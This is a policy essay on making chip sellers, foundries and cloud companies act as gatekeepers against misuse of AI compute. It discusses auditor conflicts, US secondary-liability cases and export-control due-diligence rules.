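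Enron's auditor, Andersen, went along with practices it had ample reason to object to. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* describes how Enron used separate partnerships to move assets and debts off its books. In 1999 its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, used one of these partnerships to acquire a stake in an outside company, and Enron recorded the sale as earnings.

In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee argued that Enron was too peculiar to prove that American corporate governance had failed in general, but was a model case of gatekeeper failure. He said in a Multinational Monitor interview, *Accounting For Bad Accounting*, that it would once have been irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than 1 percent of its revenue. In his account, consulting then made each client more valuable, and the Supreme Court's *Central Bank of Denver*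 decision reduced the threat of lawsuits by ending investors' suits against firms that had only aided a fraud.

Earlier scholars had expected concern for reputation to keep auditors honest. Partnoy treats reputation as an asset, which a rational gatekeeper will use up if that earns more than preserving it. The incentive to do so can be stronger for an individual partner than for the firm, because one large client may account for much of the partner's income.

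Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made auditors answer to independent directors, barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. But companies still pay for their own audits. Fox wanted an investment bank to certify each company's regular disclosures and to face limited liability if it had not investigated properly, while Coffee would have had an outside lawyer certify them.

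The same conflict has reappeared among the advisers who help companies comply with the law. Shapira describes how executives use shareholders' money to buy "plausible deniability" from these advisers, and how prosecutors often go easier on a company that has hired one. A negligence rule for cloud companies could create a similar market if hiring an outside screening firm counted as taking care, because cloud companies would then have reason to choose a firm that seldom found a problem. Shapira would make leniency depend on the adviser facing a real threat of liability, or at least public scrutiny.

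### Several gatekeepers in one chain

A customer who rents chips depends on a chip seller as well as a cloud company, and a law could make both of them check. Suppose the seller can also carry out a $50,000 check that independently catches 80 percent of offenders, and that each firm faces a $10 million penalty for an offender it lets through. If the seller doesn't check, the cloud company's own check saves it $80,000 in expected penalties, which is more than the check costs. If the seller does check, only one in five offenders reaches the cloud company, so the cloud company's check saves just $16,000 and it will skip the check. The seller can reason the same way, so neither firm will check if each wrongly assumes that the other is checking.

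Society would benefit from both checks, because the second would prevent $160,000 of expected harm for $50,000. A negligence rule can secure both by requiring each firm to check regardless of what the other does. *Multiple Gatekeepers* deals with this kind of dependence in securities fraud and compares the gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, who are legally responsible for the same injury.

Gatekeepers can also need each other's information. In the Jakarta deal, checking the server maker's ownership would have revealed a link to a blacklisted Chinese firm, while Indosat reportedly knew who would rent the chips. Tuch suggests that gatekeepers should share what they know, to address cases where none of them has enough information to become suspicious alone.

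A rule that covers only one firm in a chain can make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for medicine. The developer first brings the system to safety level x, at a cost of x². The specialist then raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². In the simplest version, revenue equals y.

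If the two split the revenue equally, the specialist will always add 0.25 to the developer's safety level, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also stops at 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets minimum levels.

| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
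|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49, which is below the product's unregulated safety level, lets the developer stop investing, because the specialist now has to bring the product up to 0.49 alone and can still make a tiny profit by doing so. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum on the specialist has this effect however the two firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety in this way, although the specialist may still pay for most of the improvement.

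Requiring both firms to invest a minimum amount in safety can make the product safer and both of them richer. The firms would like to promise each other this extra investment, but without regulation the specialist would gain by cutting back once the developer had paid for its part. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, written for Fast Company Middle East by one of the model's creators, cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

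The model also assumes that safer products earn more, which is why the developer invests in safety before any regulation. A chip seller with no commercial reason to ask what its buyers' customers are computing has no such investment to cut, so a weak duty on cloud companies probably wouldn't make it less careful. A model developer that already tests its AI systems for dangerous uses might test them less if a law made only the companies building on them responsible for safety.

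## When US courts hold suppliers liable for their customers' wrongs

American courts can make a supplier pay for a customer's wrongdoing even if no statute names the supplier as a gatekeeper. The victim sues, and a judge applies older doctrines to the chip seller or cloud company. These suits are separate from the government's penalties for breaking export controls. Three Supreme Court decisions since 2023 have made these suits much harder to win. In 2025, however, a trial court let a case against Google proceed, partly because its cloud had supplied AI chips to a chatbot company.

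### What a victim has to prove

Three doctrines matter most for AI suppliers:

| Doctrine | What the supplier must know or intend | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | It must know of the wrong and consciously take part in it | Give substantial help |
| Contributory liability for copyright infringement | It must intend customers to use its service to infringe | Encourage infringement, or provide a service tailored to it |
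| Component-maker liability | Nothing, under strict product liability | Supply a defective part that causes harm, or help build a part into a product in a way that makes the product defective and causes harm |

Courts deciding what counts as substantial help often start from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a homeowner. The court held the burglar's partner, who had kept the books for his trade in stolen goods, liable for the death. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the *Halberstam* court considered the nature of the wrongful act, the amount and duration of the help, and the helper's presence, state of mind and relationship with the wrongdoer.

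Component-maker liability suits accidents better than attacks. A chip that calculates correctly isn't defective just because its buyer uses it to design a weapon.

Knowledge is often the hardest thing to prove. Under Florida law, which a federal court applied in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an aider must actually know of the wrong, so a bank that recklessly ignores strange account activity is not liable for aiding a fraud. But Wells Fargo had to defend a suit over a Ponzi scheme partly because its own fraud investigator had examined the accounts and found unusual activity. Investigating customers can therefore increase a supplier's legal risk, much as moderating posts increased Prodigy's.

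The rule that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge only partly solves this problem. Under the test from patent cases, a company must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it (Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A cloud company that simply never set up customer checks would probably not meet that test.

### Terrorists on a public platform

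In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 federal law on aiding and abetting international terrorism. The family argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but had removed too little of its material. They also argued that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS content to users likely to be interested in it.

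The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but saw no sign that they had consciously taken part in the attack. ISIS had used the platforms like everyone else, and the family did not allege that anyone had used them to plan the attack. On the family's theory, the companies would have been liable for every ISIS attack worldwide.

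The Court weighed knowledge and help together, requiring stronger evidence of one when evidence of the other was weak. A cloud company would therefore face a far greater risk of liability if its engineers helped a customer tune a model for weapons design than if the customer had signed up online and never spoken to its staff.

The family's case rested mostly on the companies' failure to act. The Court knew of no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illegal ends, and said that even if the companies had such a duty, breaking it would not have amounted to aiding and abetting the attack. So if Congress ordered cloud companies to screen their customers but set no penalty, a victim could not count on a court to treat a skipped check as aiding and abetting an attack.

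### Guns sold through middlemen

The Mexican government estimates that up to 90 percent of the guns recovered at the country's crime scenes come from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers. A federal statute bars most suits against gun companies over criminals' misuse of their products, but makes an exception for a company that knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

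According to the opinion (FindLaw, 2025), Mexico alleged that the gun makers knew which dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling to them. Mexico also listed controls the makers could have imposed, such as forbidding bulk sales to individual customers and monitoring dealers' sales. A gatekeeper law might well require the same controls.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that responsible gun manufacturers might well impose controls on distribution, but that not doing so was only a failure to act. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale or named the rogue dealers, and the manufacturers sold to wholesalers rather than directly to dealers.

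The Court also doubted that a supplier could ever aid and abet a crime merely by selling to a dealer it knew to be rogue. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes the Court's explanation that an ordinary merchant who knows some customers will misuse his goods becomes liable only if he promotes the crime and makes it "his own". Kagan contrasted the gun makers with a pharmacy in an older case, which had encouraged a doctor's illegal purchases of narcotics as well as filling his orders.

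Nvidia's position in the Jakarta deal resembles the gun makers', because two other companies stood between it and INF Tech. If a tenant at the end of such a chain committed a crime, Nvidia would not be an accomplice merely because it knew in general that some chips reach the wrong people. But no equivalent statute protects chip companies from negligence suits, so a victim could argue that Nvidia had sold its chips carelessly. The victim would first have to persuade a court that Nvidia owed a duty of care to strangers.

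The Court threw out both the Twitter case and Mexico's before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, as Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) points out. Victims need a supplier's internal documents to show what it knew, but they must describe that knowledge plausibly before they can get the documents. A victim of AI misuse might not even know which company's chips the attacker used.

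### An internet provider that knew which accounts were infringing

Cox Communications, which sells internet access, had much more specific information about its customers. In 2013 and 2014 Sony and other record labels sent it more than 163,000 notices that identified accounts sharing pirated music. Cox had a 13-strike policy, which began with polite requests and ended with termination. Over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, so it was able to refuse service. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

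The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026, by a vote of nine to nothing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. For about 50 years, appeals courts had held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Clarence Thomas replaced this with a narrower test, under which a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. Copyright owners can prove that intent in two ways:

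- The provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it. The file-sharing company Grokster, for example, promoted its software as a tool for infringing copyright.
- The provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither, because it had sent warnings to discourage infringement and most people use the internet for other things. Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that courts should not extend such liability beyond the Supreme Court's precedents. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but complained that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

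Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony won a similar case over its Betamax video recorder, but it had no dealings with buyers after the sale and could not tell which of them would copy illegally. An internet provider has a continuing relationship with its subscribers and can act when it learns what one of them is doing. Chip sellers and cloud companies differ in the same way. That is a good reason to expect more from cloud companies, but the Court's test depends on what a provider intends, and the ability to stop an offence does not prove intent.

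Making money from an infringing customer is also not enough to make a provider liable. Under a related doctrine, vicarious liability, a company can be liable if it can supervise the infringer and benefits directly from the infringement. An appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. Some heavy users paid more for extra data, but the court saw no evidence that they bought it to infringe. A cloud company could similarly point out that it charges the same price for an hour on a chip whatever the customer computes.

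*Cox* also weakened a safe harbour that Congress created to protect internet providers from copyright damages if they had a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox's policy was too lax to qualify, but under the new test it didn't need the protection. Sotomayor wrote that the decision made the safe harbour obsolete, since internet providers no longer face a realistic risk of liability whatever they know or do. A safe harbour for cloud companies that check their customers would be equally useless unless another rule made the companies liable.

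*Cox* is a copyright decision and does not settle whether a cloud company is liable when a customer hurts someone. But it leaves a wider gap in incentives than a rule based on knowledge would, because a cloud company could know about a customer's offence and still escape liability.

### Google's chips and a chatbot company

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, became intensely attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

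According to Garcia, Google did much more than rent computing power to the company. The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left in November 2021. In 2023 Google began supplying their new company with cloud services, including specialised AI chips, in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

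Google asked the court to dismiss the claims, but in May 2025 the court let most of them proceed. A judge at this stage has to accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the court decided only that Garcia would have a valid case if she could prove those allegations.

The component-maker claim survived because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The judge noted that it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. The cloud chips counted as evidence that Google had taken a substantial part in building its models into the app, because Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without the chips.

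The aiding-and-abetting claim required actual knowledge and substantial help. The judge thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support a finding of knowledge. For substantial help, the judge distinguished Google's cloud services from Twitter's platform because Google offered them only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

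The court also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The court declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The attorney Lena Kempe concluded in *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the "entire AI supply chain could be pulled into the courtroom". That is probably too broad. Google had allegedly helped create the underlying model, studied its dangers and taken a financial stake in the company. A firm that sells standard servers to a stranger has done none of this, but a cloud company that invests in an AI developer and builds computing clusters to the developer's specifications has more reason to worry.

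Even the case against Google might have failed at trial. A Google spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google did not create, design or manage the app or any part of it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Google may have believed somebody had dealt with the early concerns about the model, in which case it might not have known the product was defective. About two weeks after the order, the Supreme Court decided the gun makers' case. That decision concerned federal law, so it does not bind Florida's courts on Florida tort law, but a defendant would cite it.

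In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the agreement "in principle" covered several lawsuits. The only precedent left is one trial judge's preliminary order, which other judges may find persuasive but do not have to follow. It could still influence suppliers, because a company that fails to get a suit dismissed has to hand over internal documents and may prefer to settle.

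### Why gatekeepers need a statute or regulation

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would restrict such suits further. It recommends that states not hold AI developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. The recommendation is not law, but Congress could enact it and override state tort law, as it did to protect gun makers.

Supporters can argue that a developer cannot foresee all its users' crimes, and that broad liability would lead it to refuse lawful users. Critics can reply with Sotomayor's objection to *Cox*, that a company that faces no liability has less reason to act on what it knows. Their case is strongest when the developer can cut off a dangerous user who has no money or lives abroad, because the victim may have nobody else to sue.

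The effect would depend on how Congress worded the law. Garcia alleged that the chatbot itself was defective, not that a user had committed a crime with it, so a ban on liability for users' crimes might not have stopped her suit. If the law covered only developers, the ordinary doctrines would still apply to chip sellers and cloud companies.

Under those doctrines, a supplier can be liable if it joins in a customer's wrongdoing, and perhaps if it is as closely involved as Google allegedly was. But they do not require suppliers to act as gatekeepers, because in all three Supreme Court cases failing to prevent misconduct was not enough for liability. State courts could go further by recognising a duty of care in negligence, but only one case at a time, after somebody had been harmed, and a cloud company would not know in advance which checks would satisfy them.

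A statute or regulation can specify the checks and penalise a company that skips them, even if no one has been hurt yet. But it has to define the duty itself. The 2016 terrorism law instead used the words "aids and abets", and the Supreme Court gave them their traditional limits. The gun statute's exception is a more useful model for lawmakers who want victims to be able to sue, because it applies when a seller knowingly breaks a specific rule about sales. If a law required a cloud company to verify who owned its customers, and made it liable for harm resulting from knowingly skipping the check, a victim would not have to prove that the company wanted the attack to succeed.

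## Chip designers, foundries and chip sellers as gatekeepers

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, and nearly all of them come from a handful of companies. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC dominates manufacturing, and ASML dominates the supply of lithography machines. A chip company's power as a gatekeeper depends on where a refused buyer can go next and on how much the company can find out before deciding whether to sell. Market dominance makes these three look like the strongest gatekeepers in the AI supply chain, but a large market share gives a company little power to block anyone who can easily replace it, as the spammers' domain registrar showed.

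| Company | What it can withhold | Where a refused buyer can turn | What it knows about the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography maker (ASML) | The machine, and years of servicing | Older machines, which make worse chips | Which factory, but not whose chips |
| Foundry (TSMC) | Manufacturing | Samsung, Intel or a Chinese foundry | How it makes the chip, and how many |
| Designer (Nvidia) | Finished chips, support and the next generation | AMD, Huawei or a smuggler | The direct buyer, sometimes the project |
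| Server maker (Aivres) | Racks of servers | Many other resellers | The buyer and the delivery address |

ASML has the most control over who can use its products. Its lithography machines are the size of a bus, so nobody can smuggle one unnoticed, and a factory can't run one for long without ASML's engineers and spare parts. But if ASML refuses to supply a factory, it blocks everything the factory would have made with the machine, including processors for phones and hospital scanners.

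A chip seller's control over a customer comes mostly at the point of sale. Once Nvidia has delivered its chips, the buyer can use them for years, rent them out or resell them. Nvidia keeps some leverage over customers who want repairs or the next generation of chips, but a shell company set up for one purchase may never come back.

A chip seller also has to accept or refuse an order as a whole. Suppose a data center orders 1,000 chips from Nvidia and plans to rent 990 to medical researchers and ten to a weapons laboratory. The data center can turn away the laboratory and still serve the researchers. Nvidia would have to refuse the whole order to keep ten chips from the laboratory, and it probably doesn't know about the laboratory anyway.

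American officials have tried to deal with this by making the seller vouch for the buyer's checks. A licensing policy for certain chips bound for China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, caps a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A seller can write that condition into a contract, but the buyer does the checking, in a country where BIS has little chance of inspecting the results.

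### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts lack direct sales data and have to work from court records, online listings and traders' accounts.

The displacement rate also depends on how many chips the refused buyers wanted, so even a precise count of smuggled chips would not be enough to calculate it. If Chinese companies wanted a million chips that they could not legally buy, 140,000 smuggled chips would put the rate at 0.14. If they wanted 200,000, the rate would be 0.7. Both figures leave out companies that rented chips abroad, as INF Tech did in Jakarta.

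Prosecutions suggest that one scheme can account for a large part of the total. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Prosecutors still had to prove the charges. At the price Indosat paid in Jakarta, $2.5 billion would buy about 57,000 chips. In a smaller case, announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

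A refused buyer can also turn to a Chinese supplier, chiefly Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If refused buyers wanted a million chips, Huawei could have supplied at most a fifth of them. That limit will loosen as China builds more factories, so a chip seller's power to block Chinese buyers is likely to shrink. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed because they spurred Chinese rivals. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the controls could plausibly help those rivals, since Huawei might win any sale Nvidia refuses.

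### The foundry's presumption

A foundry's customer designs its own chip and can lie about what the chip does. American controls depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry can't always measure. Some contracts forbid the foundry from analyzing the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer can also order a chip that falls just below the limits and pay a packaging company, which mounts finished chips in their casings, to build it into something more powerful.

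BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. So in January 2025 it reversed the burden of proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

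1. The foundry checks how it will make the chip. The rule covers logic chips, the kind that calculate, if they use the manufacturing generation called 16/14 nanometers or a finer one, or a non-planar transistor design.
2. The foundry must presume that any such chip is a restricted data-center chip, and follow the licensing rules for one, unless it can rebut the presumption.
3. It can rebut the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer qualifies as "authorized".
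4. Otherwise, it can package the chip itself, outside China and other listed places, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
5. An approved packaging company can give the same attestation in the foundry's place.

The transistor count is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, so anyone with those two numbers can make it. If a process fits 100 million per square millimeter, a chip of 250 square millimeters counts as 25 billion transistors and passes. Two of these chips in one package count as 50 billion and fail, which is why BIS wants whoever does the packaging to provide the attestation.

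The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. An authorized designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It must give the foundry information about itself, and the foundry fills in a KYC form and reports to BIS every quarter. On the form, the foundry must answer questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the foundry answers yes to a question and can't explain why, it must investigate before going ahead.

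Chip designers' authorized status was meant to be temporary. After a cutoff date, a designer keeps it only by applying for approval, and then for just 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the cutoff from April 13 to December 31, 2026.

The rule fits Kraakman's fourth condition well, that a gatekeeper can detect misconduct at reasonable cost. The foundry knows its own manufacturing process, and counting transistors takes much less work than working out what a stranger's design will do. BIS also pointed out that only a few foundries can make these chips, so a small number of companies can help verify many designers.

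But the procedure deals only with designers who lie about their chips. TSMC can make chips for Nvidia without asking where they will end up, because Nvidia is approved. That leaves Nvidia and its resellers to guard against smuggling.

### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

BIS wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical". In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the chip. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

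The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these chips. Huawei's newer processor used two of them, so this was enough for about a million processors, five times as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. If both figures are right, one screening failure at one foundry gave Huawei more AI hardware than it could have made itself in several years at that rate.

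The 2025 rule would probably have caught the order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could be neither approved nor authorized, so TSMC would have needed a transistor count and could no longer have relied on the customer's description. On a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, any chip larger than about 333 square millimeters has more than 30 billion, and chips for training AI models are often larger than that.

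The case also suggests what a foundry stands to lose. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since export law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. That would be roughly 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue, but the cost of checking orders is a better comparison for a foundry deciding how carefully to check them. Suppose one order in 1,000 is a disguised order that could bring a $1 billion fine, a check catches 80 percent of these, and the government finds a quarter of those that slip through. Checking then saves the foundry $200,000 per order in expected fines, which would pay for a fairly thorough review.

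The weak point in that calculation is the government's chance of finding out. In this case a private firm had to buy a processor and take it apart.

### Fewer ways out in November 2026

A designer could still exploit the transistor limits by setting up a company outside China and keeping each chip small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about rented chips, therefore left fewer ways to rebut the presumption. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects designers who are neither approved nor authorized, and that it depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

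The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a chip designer now needs approved or authorized status, or its chips need a licence, if it or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another listed country of concern. Transistor counts from a foundry or an approved packaging company no longer help such a designer avoid the licence requirement. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, or with an ultimate parent there, because BIS saw a higher risk of diversion in those countries.

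| Designer without approved or authorized status | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, chip with 10 billion transistors | Transistor count rebuts the presumption | Count no longer helps |
| Malaysian company, same chip | Transistor count rebuts the presumption | Count no longer helps, but the company can apply for approval |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, same chip | Transistor count rebuts the presumption | Count no longer helps, and the company can't be approved |
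| Any of these, chip with 60 billion transistors | Presumption stands | Presumption stands |

The change replaces a test of the chip with a test of the company. It should catch more disguised orders, since a front company in Malaysia can shrink its chips but can't easily change who owns it, but it will also block more harmless orders. A chip with 10 billion transistors might run a car or a network switch, and under the earlier rule its designer could show that it was too small to matter. Small designers relied on that option most, according to 이, because few of them had approved status. Korean packaging companies also stand to lose business, as six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

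A day after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC was telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below. An affected order isn't necessarily illegal, so some of the customers are probably honest. Some over-blocking was predictable, since the designer, rather than TSMC, bears most of the cost when a lawful chip arrives late.

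### Nvidia and a customer in Singapore

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that became a very large buyer of its chips, raise a different worry, that a seller may not want to know what its customer is doing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

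AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) describes Megaspeed as headquartered in Singapore, while Johnson calls it a Chinese company. The difference matters because, since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, regardless of the chips' destination. Greenberg Traurig's law firm alert *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts that BIS had to repeat this in May 2026, after its decision not to enforce a different rule had left some sellers unsure. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were headquartered in China, Nvidia would have needed licences even for chips that never left Southeast Asia.

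Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence that anyone had diverted chips. A visit can establish whether chips are missing. If 5 percent of a customer's chips are gone, an inspector who looks for 100 of them at random has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing, provided the customer hasn't filled the gaps with borrowed servers. But an inspector can't tell by counting chips whether a company in Shanghai is renting the ones still in place.

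The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed when Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. Huang left after media reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of being a Chinese government agent. AP could not independently confirm the reports. Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously". Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) describes a company plunged into crisis. None of this establishes that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

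Nvidia's commercial incentive to sell to Megaspeed depended on whether other customers were waiting for the chips. If Nvidia keeps 70 percent of its revenue after paying to make its chips, it would have given up $8.4 billion by refusing all of Megaspeed's reported $12 billion in business and leaving the chips in a warehouse. If other customers had been waiting to buy them at the same price, refusing would have cost almost nothing. Patience reports that in October 2026 Huang described the second situation, saying that when a customer's site is delayed, Nvidia ships the computing power somewhere else.

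As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can probably turn away suspect customers without losing sales, so a fairly small penalty should be enough to make it careful. The shortage may not last, though. Nvidia also gains extra demand when Chinese companies that can't buy leading chips directly rent them from someone who can, but only if it doesn't look too closely at who is renting. This gives it a conflict of interest much like that of an auditor paid by its client.

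It may matter who inside the company can refuse a sale. Nvidia named its first board chair the day Huang resigned. Until then it had only a lead independent director, and Patience notes that the chief executive set the board's agendas. An employee who doubted a large customer the chief executive favored would have had few people to appeal to. Making export-compliance staff report to independent directors, as auditors have had to since Enron, would address this problem more directly than a new chair does.

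### Following the chip after the sale

Several proposals would keep the seller involved after delivery. The best known is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods in the draft as facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill.

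Locating chips by signal is the most demanding method. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. The signal must travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows the chip to be at most 150 kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers and can't be in China. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only lengthen that time.

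The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but says they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the magazine had also asked Nvidia in October about its Fleet Intelligence software. Foster's account is weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass and is relying on his memory of an unrecorded conversation, but the physics of timing a signal is not in dispute.

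Companies that would sell the verification technology are more supportive. Three of them, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders that reliable verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals. They acknowledged that they would benefit, but their argument still has some force, because a government that can tell where chips are has less reason to ban sales to an entire country.

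Nvidia has publicly objected mainly to a more drastic idea, giving someone the power to disable a chip remotely. In an August 2025 blog post, it argued that any built-in kill switch or backdoor would give hackers a weakness to exploit and endanger the hospitals and other services that depend on its chips. It distinguished these from optional software that the owner controls. The security argument is serious, because a stolen key could in principle shut down thousands of data centers at once, but it applies much less to a chip that only answers a timing signal.

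Without a kill switch, location verification mostly lets the seller report smuggled chips, not disable them. A smuggler can keep a chip offline, and the seller then learns only that the chip has stopped responding. That would still be useful against a customer who wants to buy again, because Nvidia could withhold the next shipment until the customer had accounted for the last one. Withholding shipments would not deter a shell company that has already bought what it needs.

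Verification also wouldn't have flagged the 2,300 chips in Jakarta, because Aivres had sold them for installation there. They would have responded to every signal on time while INF Tech used them from Shanghai.

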